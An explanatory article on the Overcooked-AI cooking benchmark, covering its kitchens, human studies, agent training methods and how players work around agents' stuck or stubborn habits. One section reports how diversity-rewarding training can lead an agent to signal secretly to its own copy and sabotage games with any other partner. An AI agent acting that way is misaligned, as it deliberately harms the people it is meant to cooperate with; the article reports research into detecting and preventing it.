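# How people work around the habits of AI partners in Overcooked-AI

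## What is Overcooked-AI, and how are people tested with its agents?

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game that researchers use to study how people and trained computer agents work together. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. Each delivery earns both cooks the same points. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplifying the 2016 commercial video game *Overcooked*. They wanted a task where coordination is hard and deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error towards a reward) works well.

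The game has since become a standard test. The developers' package page, HumanCompatibleAI's *Cooperative multi-agent environment based on Overcooked*, describes it as a benchmark for human-AI teamwork and lets visitors play with a few trained agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still uses the original five kitchens and points per soup.

Most of this research is about training better agents. People matter to it because a trained agent has fixed habits of moving and working, and anyone who plays with it has to put up with those habits or work around them.

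### One soup, step by step

On each time step, a cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with the tile in front. The effect of an interaction depends on that tile and on what the cook is holding. For example, a cook with empty hands takes an item from a dispenser, and a cook holding an onion puts it down on an empty counter. Cooks and counter tiles can each hold only one item. The onion and dish dispensers never run out.

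A soup goes like this:

1. A cook takes an onion from a dispenser, carries it to a pot and drops it in.
2. Either cook does the same twice more. With the third onion the pot starts cooking by itself.
3. The pot cooks for 20 steps.
4. A cook takes a dish from the dish dispenser, carries it to the pot and lifts the soup into it.
5. The same cook carries the soup to the serving window and hands it over. Both players receive 20 points.

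Making and serving a three-onion soup takes some walking and at least nine interactions: six to move the onions from dispenser to pot, and one each to pick up a dish, fill it with soup and deliver it at the serving window. Each part of the work, such as filling a pot or fetching a dish, is a subtask, and the two cooks can divide the subtasks however they like.

The cooks get in each other's way when they divide the tasks badly. While the pot cooks, one cook should probably fetch a dish. If both do, one of them has a dish nobody needs and must put it on a free counter before picking up another onion. The cooks also can't walk through each other, so one who stands in front of the pot keeps the other out. None of the six actions sends a message, so a player who wants the partner to deal with the dishes can only leave them alone and hope the partner fetches them.

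The rules vary a little between studies. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the game with tomatoes instead of onions. Their version ran at 300 steps a minute, compared with 400 in the 2019 study, so a soup took four seconds to cook instead of three. Newer versions of the original code allow recipes with other ingredients and require one more interaction to start the pot. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) removed that extra interaction because it changes how the game feels to a human player.

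### The five original kitchens

A layout is the map of one kitchen, showing where the counters, pots, dispensers and serving window are. The rules are the same in every layout, but the coordination problem changes. *LLM-Coordination* (2023), in which language models play the cooks, lists passing objects and making way for one another among the skills the layouts require.

Cramped Room is the simplest layout. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a tiny space with one pot and one serving point. Both cooks constantly need the same few tiles, so they collide easily. They have little strategy to agree on, and the difficulty is deciding who steps aside and when.

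Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook in a separate room, with two pots that both can reach. In the left room the ingredients are far from the pots and the serving window is close, and the reverse is true in the right room. Either cook can do the whole job alone, but the team does better if the right-hand cook fills pots and the left-hand cook delivers. Carroll and colleagues give an example of this going wrong. The person is in the right room, near the dishes and a finished soup, and probably means to deliver it. The agent's best move would be to deliver that soup while the person tops up the other pot. But if the agent goes for a dish, assuming the person will turn back for an onion, both cooks end up getting dishes and the second pot stays unfilled.

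In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop between the bottom left and top right corners. They can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and Strouse and colleagues describe the two arrangements as equally successful. If the cooks choose different directions, they meet head on and one has to back up. A choice like this, among several equally good ways to coordinate, is called a convention. Driving on the left is a familiar example, since the side hardly matters as long as everyone picks the same one.

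Forced Coordination puts the cooks in separate rooms. The left room has the ingredients and dishes, and the right room has the pots and the serving window, so one cook has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other across a counter. The cooks can't collide, but neither can serve a soup alone, so a person with an idle partner can't make up for it by working harder.

Counter Circuit is a larger loop, with pots, onions, dishes and serving points on its four sides and a long counter in the middle. One cook can make soup alone by walking all the way round. It is faster for one cook to put onions on the middle counter and the other to pick them up on the far side and drop them in the pots. Carroll and colleagues call this strategy non-obvious, and it only works if the partner collects the onions. As in the ring, the cooks also have to coordinate which way they walk.

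These differences affect how people can cope with a difficult partner. A player in Counter Circuit can give up on the partner and still score, but a player in Forced Coordination can't score alone, so any adjustment has to keep the partner working.

### Agents, habits and workarounds

The agents in these studies differ mainly in the company they kept during training:

- A self-play (SP) agent trains only with copies of itself.
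- Population training gives the agent a pool of different partner agents.
- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is population training in which the pool holds independent self-play agents and their earlier, weaker versions.
- Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) is population training in which some pool partners pursue randomly drawn private rewards instead of the game's score.
- A human-aware agent trains with a model that imitates recorded human play. The papers label it PPO_BC or BCP.

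A habit is a pattern in an agent's behaviour that persists whether or not it suits the partner. For example, an agent might always walk the ring clockwise, whatever the other cook does, or fill the same pot every time.

A workaround is a change a player makes to their route, timing or role because of an agent's habit. A person playing with the clockwise agent might start walking clockwise too, wait in a corner until it passes, or handle the dishes while the agent handles the onions.

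Under this definition, a researcher needs some idea of what the player would have done with another partner, and some reason to think that the agent's habit caused the change, before calling something a workaround. The score (the team's reward, or the number of soups, in one timed game) cannot establish either. A smooth game with no collisions could mean either that the agent made room for the person or that the person learned to keep out of the agent's way.

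Two more measures come up throughout the literature. A preference rating is a player's stated liking for a partner, given as a ranking, a choice between two partners or a survey answer. Exposure is the number of episodes a player has with the same agent on the same layout. An episode is one timed game, after which the kitchen resets.

Testing with people is slow and costs money, so researchers often pair an agent with a human proxy first, which is a model that imitates human play and does not learn. To make their proxy, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in each kitchen. They dropped the pairs that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left between 12 and 17 recordings per kitchen, and split these into two groups. They used one group to build the imitation model for training the human-aware agent and the other to build the proxy for testing, so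 that the agent would not be tested with the same model it had trained with.

A proxy reproduces the moves that people tended to make in similar situations. When the 2019 models stayed in the same position for three steps or more, a hand-written rule made them take a random action. That may well free a stuck cook, but a person would try to work out what the partner was doing. A proxy can get past a partner's habit by chance, but it can't notice the habit and plan around it. Yu and colleagues add that the 2019 models capture only some of the ways real players divide the cooking and deliveries. Studying workarounds therefore requires human players.

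### Three ways of putting people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues introduced the game and ran the first human study with it, recruiting 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order, in episodes of 400 steps, and knew that their partner was an AI. The researchers had trained a separate agent for each layout, so participants got a new partner of the same type each time the layout changed. The researchers measured the average reward per episode. The paper doesn't mention asking participants how they liked their partner, and they would have had no other type to compare it with.

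This is a reasonable way to find out which training method earns more points with people, but it provides limited evidence about workarounds. Recordings of the games can show a player adjusting within an episode, such as by taking another route after bumping into the agent twice. But the study never shows the same person with a different type of partner. If people with self-play agents kept to one side of Cramped Room more than people with human-aware agents did, the cause could be the agents or differences between the players in each group, since an even split puts only 20 people in each. The recordings of human pairs help somewhat, because they show how people use each kitchen when the partner is also human.

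Because the kitchens come in a fixed order, everyone reaches the fifth with practice in four others. If players behave differently there, the cause could be the layout, the new agent or experience with the controls.

Besides games with broken recordings, the researchers removed 41 games in which the person made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or interfered with it, for instance by getting in its way. Of these, 15 were with population-trained agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with human-aware ones. Carroll and colleagues guess that these participants knew their partner was an AI and wanted to see where it would break. Removing the games makes sense for comparing scores, and an appendix gives the analysis with them included, but they are useful for studying workarounds. Blocking an agent on purpose is a good way to learn whether it will ever go around you, and a player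 who spends a minute on that may play better with the agent later. The study couldn't test this because participants didn't play another game with the same agent.

Strouse and colleagues compared training methods by having each participant play with agents from several of them. The 114 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific. After some tutorial pages and a solo practice episode, each played 20 one-minute episodes, four on each of the five layouts, with the layouts in shuffled order. The researchers drew four different agents for each layout, one per episode. After every two episodes, participants used a five-point scale to say which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. A final questionnaire invited open-ended comments.

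This setup lets researchers compare how the same person plays in the same kitchen with different partners. If someone walks clockwise with one agent and anticlockwise with the next, the partner is a likely reason. The order of the agents is shuffled so that practice doesn't favour any one of them. The researchers also used the recorded actions to measure how much of an episode each cook spent moving and, in kitchens with two pots, how evenly each cook used them. These measures are indirect, since a cook who stands still may be stuck behind the partner or waiting for a soup.

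The weakness of swapping partners every minute is that players have little time to use what they learn about each one. A player who works out after 50 seconds that the partner always takes the same route has only ten seconds left to use the discovery. Habits may also carry over from one partner to the next. Someone who has just learned to wait for an agent that doesn't give way might keep waiting for one that would. This makes it hard to tell whether a player is responding to the current partner or still acting on what they learned from an earlier one.

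Pay probably mattered too. Participants earned 10 cents for every dish served, and the average bonus of $6.74 was larger than the base payment of $4.00. This gave them a good reason to work around an agent's habits when doing so brought in more soup. It also meant they lost potential earnings if they stopped cooking to test the agent, as some of the Mechanical Turk players had done for fun. The written comments partly make up for this, since players could mention adjustments that wouldn't show up in a log. But they wrote them only after 20 episodes with changing partners, so a remark about "some of my partners" is hard to link to a particular agent.

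Yu and colleagues made free exploration part of the experiment. They recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 through a public advertisement, and over 90 percent of them had never played Overcooked. Each volunteer played in only one kitchen layout, with 12 people assigned to each. Three layouts were original (Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit), and two were new ones with tomatoes. Every volunteer played with the same four kinds of agent: FCP, HSP, MEP and TrajDiv. MEP and TrajDiv are also population-trained, with methods that encourage variety among the partners in the pool.

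The session had two stages. In the first, volunteers played freely with all four agents, without a time limit, to explore how the agents behaved. They then commented on the agents and ranked them by how much they had helped. In the second stage, volunteers were told to score as high as possible over 24 games. They played six games with each agent, three in each of the two player positions.

Of the three designs, this one gives volunteers the most opportunity to work around an agent's habits, because they can test its limits without penalty and then use what they found in several games. Yu and colleagues also noted that people told to score high may simply adapt to the agent's strategy, in which case a good score is weak evidence of how cooperative the agent was. They therefore also counted specific actions, such as how often the players passed onions over the middle counter in Counter Circuit.

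Volunteers ranked the agents after the free play and before the scored games, so the ranking reflects what they thought of each agent while exploring. It doesn't show whether they came to like an awkward partner after learning to handle it, or got tired of handling it. The free play also had no set length, so volunteers may have started the scored games with quite different amounts of practice.

The studies should also be compared with care because their agents move at different speeds. Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before every step the agent took, because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with a partner so fast that they could contribute little. A slow agent is easier to read and gives a player more time to get around it, but it also spends longer in the doorway. Waiting for it to move is different from waiting for an agent at full speed, so the timing of workarounds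 in this study does not transfer directly to the others.

Each volunteer played in only one kitchen, so the study cannot show whether a trick learned in one layout works in another. With only 12 people per kitchen, one or two unusual players can noticeably shift an average.

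## How does training give an agent its habits?

An agent in these studies starts out acting at random. When a sequence of actions earns points, the training algorithm makes those actions more likely, and over millions of steps the agent settles into routines that score well. Which routines score well depends on the partner, so an agent's training partners explain many of its habits.

Suppose each cook in Coordination Ring picks a direction and keeps to it for a whole episode. The team delivers 10 soups if the directions match and 2 if they clash. These numbers are made up for illustration.

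| | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent walks clockwise** | 10 | 2 |
| **Agent walks anticlockwise** | 2 | 10 |

If the partner walks clockwise with probability p, walking clockwise earns 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p soups on average, and walking anticlockwise earns 10 − 8p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.5.

In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so p describes them both. Suppose chance raises p to 0.55 early in training. Walking clockwise is now worth 6.4 soups and walking anticlockwise 5.6, so the agent starts walking clockwise more often. Its copy does the same, which widens the gap, and p ends up close to 1. In another training run with a different random start, p may end up close to 0.

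A third strategy is to wait until the partner commits to a direction and then follow. If waiting loses one soup, following earns 9 whichever way the partner goes. Committing earns only 6 on average with a stranger who is equally likely to go either way. But it earns 10 with a copy of the agent that always walks clockwise, so self-play pushes the agent away from following. Even if waiting lost no soups, the two strategies would tie in self-play, and the agent would have no reason to learn to follow.

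*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) contrasts self-play in cooperative games with self-play in competitive ones, where it works very well. In a competitive game, a player training against itself keeps meeting an opponent that exploits its latest weakness, so it has to keep trying new things. Two cooks with a good arrangement don't have that pressure, because if one departs from it alone, both lose points.

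The same problem arises outside kitchens. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) gives the example of self-driving cars that learn in simulation not to crash into each other, but then drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they join. Agents from separate training runs have no good way to choose between equivalent options when they meet (*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2020). *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Slowing down, like waiting in the ring, is sensible when a robot meets a stranger but wastes time when it meets a copy of itself.

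### Self-play

An agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when a cook with policy π₁ plays with a cook with policy π₂. Self-play looks for the π that maximises J(π, π), the average score when both cooks use the same policy. This score doesn't measure how well the agent plays with other partners, so a policy can maximise it and still fail with all of them.

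Carroll and colleagues called their self-play agents in Coordination Ring "headstrong". For any given part of the job, an agent usually expected either clockwise or anticlockwise movement, but not both, and it kept colliding with people who went the other way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. These observations are informal but fit the payoff table. Two copies of an agent can do fine sharing one pot, and after a while neither gets any practice with soup in the other pot.

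The self-play agent in the 2019 study could repeat a failed move because its network had no memory. The network assigned a probability to each action based only on the current state of the kitchen. If the agent walked into someone who was standing still, nothing on the grid changed, so the probabilities stayed the same. When one action had nearly all the probability, the agent kept trying it until the person moved. A copy of the agent would probably have moved already, so the habit didn't lower the agent's reward in training.

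Carroll and colleagues saw an extreme case when they paired a proxy with agents that planned their moves by search. Both partners always took their top-ranked action, and the pairs often got stuck in loops for the rest of the episode. An agent with memory can detect that it is stuck, but it also needs training that rewards doing so. Strouse and colleagues gave all their agents a memory, but players still complained that their partners got stuck.

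### Population play

One possible remedy is to train each agent with more partners. In population play, a group of agents train together in random pairs, and each is trained to maximise its average score with the others. Strouse and colleagues used a group of 32.

But the partners are learning too. Suppose 60 percent of the group walk the ring clockwise. By the table above, a clockwise walker averages 6.8 soups and an anticlockwise walker 5.2, so the minority switch, and the advantage of joining the majority grows as it gets larger. The group ends up with one convention, and its agents get no practice at yielding. Strouse and colleagues make the point more generally, writing that when everyone shares the score, population play encourages agents to play alike, which leaves them not very different from self-play agents.

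Carroll and colleagues used a version that probably made this worse. They trained only three agents, and after each round they replaced the weakest with a copy of the best, slightly altering training settings such as the learning rate. Those settings affect how the copy learns from then on, but they don't make it walk the other way. The resulting agents failed with people in the same general way as agents trained by self-play.

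### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues trained their human-aware agent in two steps. First they built an imitation model, H, by behaviour cloning, which meant training a network to predict the recorded player's action from the situation in the kitchen. Then they froze H, treated it as part of the kitchen, and trained the agent to maximise J(π, H). Because H never changes, only the agent can adapt. People have no fixed preference for a direction in the ring, so an agent that always goes one way should lose points when paired with a reasonable model of them.

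In the first attempts, training with a competent H from the beginning gave agents a new bad habit in most kitchens. H earned points by itself, and the agent shared them while doing very little, so it never learned to cook well. To fix this, the researchers started with pure self-play and phased H in gradually. In Cramped Room, the share of self-play fell from 100% to zero between 500,000 and 3 million steps. Forced Coordination didn't need this, since neither cook can score there alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, the finished agent still left most of the hard work to the human model from one of the two starting positions.

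The agents otherwise did well, using both pots and either leading or following in the ring. An agent with an onion tended to adapt to the person's route, but one taking a dish to a finished soup kept to the shorter path even when a person was in the way. This may be because a hand-written rule made the imitation model take random actions when it was stuck. If pushing against the model soon clears the path, the agent has little reason to go round.

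This method depends heavily on how well H models people. In the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts, H was a very poor model, so the agent learned to expect a partner that behaved differently from real people.

Carroll and colleagues also considered that training with H may have worked because H is erratic, which exposes the agent to a wider range of situations, and not because H resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should then also have made agents more robust, and it hadn't. Later results with FCP make this explanation look stronger than it did in 2019.

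### Fictitious Co-Play

FCP uses no human data. Strouse and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random starting network, so that different agents could arrive at different conventions. They saved each agent three times: before any training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners for the training cost of 32.
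2. They froze the whole pool and trained a new agent to maximise its average score with partners drawn from it. In other words, they looked for the best response to the pool, the π that maximises the average of J(π, πᵢ) over the partners πᵢ.

Freezing the pool solves the problem in population play, because the partners can't drift towards the new agent's convention and it has to adapt to theirs. If half the pool walks clockwise round the ring and half walks anticlockwise, an agent earns 9 soups by following its partner's direction and 6 by committing to one of its own, whereas self-play favours committing.

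To find out which part of the pool mattered, the researchers removed the earlier, weaker versions and trained again. They also tried to make up for the loss by using partner networks that differed in width and in whether they had memory. The table gives the average number of deliveries per 540-step episode across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full FCP | No past checkpoints | No past checkpoints, varied networks |
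|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The agent in the middle column learned to play with 32 separately trained partners, so it had probably encountered more than one convention. But none of those partners hesitated, left onions in unhelpful places or stood still. When paired with the human proxy, the agent delivered fewer than half as many soups as the full version did.

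With a random partner (bottom row), full FCP made 8.6 deliveries and the agent trained only with experts made 1.0. A random partner contributes almost nothing, but lack of help can't explain the lower score, because full FCP had the same handicap and one cook can make soup alone in four of the five kitchens. It seems the agent trained with experts had come to depend on its partner being in the right place and doing its share on time.

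Stubbornness has at least two sources. The agent may be committed to one convention, or it may never have learned what to do when a partner is in the wrong place. The second looks very important here, and it matters with people, since Strouse and colleagues found that their human players rarely moved. In training, self-play and population-play agents don't encounter such partners, but FCP agents do, because some of their partners are untrained.

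FCP's training partners included untrained agents, so it was likely to do well with more of them, and the proxy row is a fairer test. Removing the past checkpoints also cuts the pool from 96 partners to 32, which could account for part of the drop. The smaller pool probably doesn't explain all of it, since the pool with varied networks also had 32 partners and did better. Every version kept the separately trained agents, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the variety of conventions helps. The main finding held up with people, who also delivered significantly fewer soups with the agent trained without past checkpoints.

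FCP also beat the human-aware agent, even when both played with the human proxy. This suggests that training with varied partners provides much of the benefit that training with humanlike partners seemed to provide in 2019. But the human-aware agent in this comparison trained with a fairly weak imitation model, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues had, and used half the data for that model.

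### Hidden-utility self-play

The partners in an FCP pool differ in skill and convention, but they all trained for the same reward, so they can share the same preference. Yu and colleagues saw this in Distant Tomato, one of their new kitchens, where onion soup and tomato soup are both valid orders but tomatoes take much more walking. Every agent in their FCP pool converged on onion soup, so the final agent learned to cook only onion soup and would put an onion in a pot that its partner was filling with tomatoes.

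HSP adds partners with other goals. Each has a private reward, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ..., where each φ records a type of game event, such as picking up an item or delivering a soup, and each w is a randomly drawn weight. For example, a partner with a large weight on putting tomatoes in pots and zero on everything else would keep filling pots and never serve a soup.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights and train two agents together, one for the private reward and one for the game's score. Keep the first, and repeat with new weights.
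2. Count how often each event happens with each of these partners, and filter out near-duplicates. The algorithm starts with a random partner and keeps adding whichever one differs most from those already chosen.
3. Fill the other half of the pool with agents trained on the game's reward. Yu and colleagues used MEP agents here, whose training includes a bonus for variety.
4. Train the final agent for the game's score with partners drawn at random from the pool, which has 36 members.

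Removing either the filter or the conventional MEP agents lowered scores with the human proxy in Counter Circuit. Removing the filter also lowered them in Coordination Ring, even though the pool grew to 54 partners. Adding partners doesn't help if they are near-copies of existing ones, or if none of the partners is trained to score well.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a stable choice under some hidden reward. In theory, then, hidden rewards can represent any person who plays consistently and doesn't adapt. In practice, the rewards depend on a chosen list of events, and Yu and colleagues' list covers handling items and earning rewards. It doesn't obviously cover habits such as standing in a doorway or walking anticlockwise. HSP should therefore improve an agent's flexibility about who does which job more than its flexibility about who walks where.

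The scores with the human proxy are consistent with this, though the differences are small. In Coordination Ring, where the difficulty is mostly movement, FCP, MEP and HSP all scored between 160 and 164. HSP's clearest lead was in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks have to divide the work. It scored about 300 in one position and 217 in the other, while the best scores among the alternatives were 292 and 204. In Counter Circuit, HSP beat FCP, but MEP, which doesn't use private rewards, did at least as well as HSP.

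### How rewarding difference can teach sabotage

FCP leaves the variety of conventions to chance. If 30 of the 32 agents happen to walk clockwise, the final agent gets little practice with partners that walk counterclockwise. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) reward agents directly for following different conventions.

They argue that counting different actions is a poor way to measure how much conventions differ, because two cooks can take different routes to the onions and still work together perfectly. Instead they use cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. If the pair scores badly, their conventions conflict. Each new agent therefore trains to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier agents. It maximises J(π, π) − αJ(π, π\*), where π\* is the earlier agent it works best with and α sets how much the score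 with that agent counts.

Suppose the first agent walks clockwise, with the illustrative payoffs and α = 1. A second agent gets 10 − 10 = 0 if it also walks clockwise and 10 − 2 = 8 if it walks anticlockwise, so it learns to walk anticlockwise, as intended.

The second agent has an easier way to score badly with strangers. It can also walk clockwise, but begin each episode by leaving a plate in an odd place. Its copy picks the plate up, and they cook as normal. Any other partner ignores the plate, and the agent then sabotages the game. If the signal lowers the score by half a soup and the sabotage brings it to zero, this strategy gets 9.5 − 0 = 9.5, which is higher than the 8 from the honest strategy. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. Any person who plays with this agent will fail the handshake without knowing there was one.

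Their method, CoMeDi, counters this with mixed play. Up to a random point in the episode, the actions come from a random mixture of self-play and cross-play, and points scored in this part don't count. After that, the agent plays with its copy and is rewarded for the points they score. The full objective is J(π, π) − αJ(π, π\*) + βJₘ(π, π\*), where Jₘ is the mixed-play score and β is its weight. The agent can no longer conclude from an untouched plate that its partner is a stranger, because it may be about to continue from that position with its copy, and sabotage would then lose it points.

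Sarkar and colleagues tested how the weight on mixed play affects agents' behavior in a toy game where two players stand on a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed play, a player stepped off in 16 percent of cross-play games, which looks like deliberate sabotage. A weight of 0.25 stopped this, and 0.5 gave the best convention. At 1.0, the new agent behaved identically to the first in 24 percent of games, so the pressure to cooperate had begun to eliminate the variety between agents.

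Once the pool of conventions is ready, a final agent learns to imitate all of them while also playing well with itself. The pool for the Coordination Ring layout had eight conventions, and people scored higher on that layout with the CoMeDi agent than with a self-play agent.

Mixed play may not completely prevent self-sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, include CoMeDi among the methods that still produce it. They require an agent's policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner. This allows walking anticlockwise, which is best with an anticlockwise partner, but rules out blocking the kitchen all game, which isn't best with any partner. They enforce this by training the agent only to score well with a partner called a manipulator, which plays in whatever way steers the agent towards a new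 convention. They report that this eliminates the sabotage. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) stays closer to mixed play and proposes simulated self-play that starts from situations reached in cross-play.

### Training in many kitchens

Another approach is to keep training the agent with a copy of itself but vary the kitchen layout. Carroll and colleagues suggested this in 2019. They reasoned that an agent that has to work in any layout might need more general ways to coordinate, perhaps the same ones people use.

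In what Jha and colleagues call Cross-Environment Cooperation, the agent still trains by self-play, but it maximises its average score over many kitchens. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the pots, dispensers and serving points at random, and rotates the result. It can produce about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

They first tested the idea in a simpler game. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. Which player takes which square is a matter of convention. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed version often failed with partners from other training runs. FCP agents coped with new partners but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained by self-play on randomised versions had never seen the fixed version, but they scored 0.931 on it with new partners. Perfect responses would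 score 0.955. One plausible reason is that random positions often put one square closer to one player. The rule "take the nearer square" then works in almost every version, and separate training runs can all discover it.

A loop is harder because neither direction is better in general. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined agents that had each trained by self-play across many kitchens. When holding an onion and facing up in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some agents preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Training in many kitchens hadn't removed the convention.

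Training in many kitchens may have made agents' conventions less varied, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each pool differ in their action probabilities in the same situation, with zero meaning they all act alike. In Coordination Ring, the many-kitchen pool scored 0.245 and the FCP pool 0.384. In Asymmetric Advantages, the many-kitchen pool scored higher, at 0.387 to the FCP pool's 0.242. The measure is only rough evidence about conventions because it also counts the harmless differences in actions that Sarkar and colleagues warn about.

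Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines the two kinds of variety. They train partners by self-play across many kitchens, save early, middle and late versions of six of them, and freeze the pool. The final agent then trains with random partners from this pool in random kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar agents. The complete method outscored the alternatives on average in the five original kitchens, none of which it had trained in, and scored highest with people in the two kitchens they played.

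The table lists the habits that each kind of training should remove and those it is likely to leave. Much of it is inferred from the training partners, and these inferences can be checked only in games with people.

| Training | Should remove | Likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Clumsy cooking | One direction, one pot, no plan for a blocked path |
| Population play | Little more than self-play does | Much the same habits, shared by the whole group |
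| Human-aware | Ignoring routes and pots that people often use | Pushing through where the human model gave way; idling where it did the work |
| FCP | Insisting on one direction; breaking down with slow or confused partners | Ignoring jobs that no reward-seeking partner does |
| HSP | Ignoring a partner's unusual choice of work | Movement habits outside its list of events |
| CoMeDi | Commitment to one convention | Some sabotage; little practice with unskilled partners |
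| Cross-Environment Cooperation | Routines that suit only one map | Arbitrary choices that recur everywhere, such as which way to walk round a loop |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Map-specific routines and insisting on one direction | Trouble with behaviour missing from its six partners |

People can learn an agent's habits and plan around them, but the imitation models and the partner pools in FCP, HSP and Cross-Environment Co-Play cannot because they are frozen. The partners in self-play and population play keep learning, but they tend to end up with the same habits as the agent. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their human-aware agent could not learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because its training partner did not adapt.

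## What do players do when an agent blocks the way or gets stuck?

In most of the cases researchers describe, the player gives way. The agent keeps pushing forward or stands still until the player steps aside, takes another route or does the job the agent is waiting for. The player is usually the one who adapts because a person remembers that the last attempt failed and tries something else.

### How two cooks get into a loop

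The joint state is the full situation in the kitchen, including where both cooks stand, which way they face, what they hold, and what is in the pots and on the counters. A cook is memoryless if it chooses its action based only on the current joint state, and deterministic if it always chooses the same action in the same state.

If both cooks are memoryless and deterministic, the joint state determines both actions, and the rules of the game turn those actions into exactly one next state. So if the cooks return to a state they were in k steps ago, they repeat those k steps until the episode ends.

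A loop is a problem when it contains no delivery. Two cooks who fill a pot, serve the soup and walk back to where they started are also in a loop, but a productive one. A cooking soup can sometimes end an unproductive loop, because its progress is part of the joint state and the cooks may act differently once it is ready. If nothing is cooking, only the cooks can change the state of the kitchen.

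Suppose a corridor one tile wide has tiles numbered 1 to 5, with a recess beside tile 4 where a cook can stand. The agent starts at tile 1 with an onion and is heading out past tile 5. The player starts at tile 5 with a soup and wants to reach tile 1. In *Overcooked*, if both cooks try to enter the same tile at the same time, neither moves, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains.

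| Step | Agent | Player | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tile 1 | Tile 5 | They set off towards each other |
| 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 4 | One empty tile is left between them |
| 2 | Tile 2 | Tile 4 | Both try to enter tile 3 and fail |
| 3 | Tile 2 | Tile 4 | They try again and fail again |
| 4 | Tile 3 | Recess | The player steps aside |
| 5 | Tile 4 | Recess | The agent walks past |
| 6 | Tile 5 | Recess | The player waits for the corridor to clear |
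| 7 | Gone | Tile 4 | The player comes back out |
| 10 | Gone | Tile 1 | The player arrives |

The joint state after step 2 is the same as after step 1, so two memoryless, deterministic cooks would stay at tiles 2 and 4 for the rest of the episode. Here the player breaks the loop at step 4. The trip takes ten steps instead of four, with two steps lost to failed attempts and four to stepping aside, waiting and coming back. A player who already knew the agent wouldn't stop could enter the recess at step 2, saving each cook two steps.

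If two cooks yield in the same way when they meet, they stay stuck until one of them does something different. For example, if each backs up one tile and then tries again, they move from tiles 2 and 4 to tiles 1 and 5, return to 2 and 4, and back up again.

Many trained agents choose their actions with some randomness, so they can escape eventually. If an agent pushes forward with probability 0.98, it does something else once every 50 steps on average. The 2019 study ran at 400 steps a minute, so 50 steps took 7.5 seconds. Most people would probably have moved by then, and the agent's other action might not free it anyway, since it could be an attempt to interact with a wall, which does nothing.

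### Random moves and wrong predictions

Carroll and colleagues found that two kinds of artificial player got stuck in loops. The first kind, models that imitated people, sometimes walked into each other over and over. To fix this, the researchers made a model take a random action after three steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, this rule had no other significant effect on the models' behavior.

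The rule would clear the corridor, but clumsily, because giving way takes several steps in the right order and the rule supplies one step at a time without any plan. If an imitation model took the player's place, and all six actions were equally likely when it picked at random, each random action would have a one in six chance of taking it into the recess. On the next step, the model would head for tile 4 again just as the agent tried to enter from tile 3, and they would be stuck in a new place. The model would need another random action to keep it out of the way. If it randomly backed up to tile 5 instead of entering the recess, the jam would move one tile along.

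The second kind was the planning agent, which predicted its partner's moves using a model of that partner. The researchers made the agent and the human models deterministic to keep the search manageable. The planner did well when its model matched its partner exactly, but it often got stuck when it planned with one imitation model and played with another.

This can happen in the corridor. Suppose the planner's model predicts that the partner will step into the recess, so the best plan is to walk straight ahead. The partner doesn't step aside, and neither cook moves. If the planner replans from the same joint state, it gets the same prediction and makes the same move. Replanning at every step therefore doesn't help an agent that keeps no record of its failed predictions.

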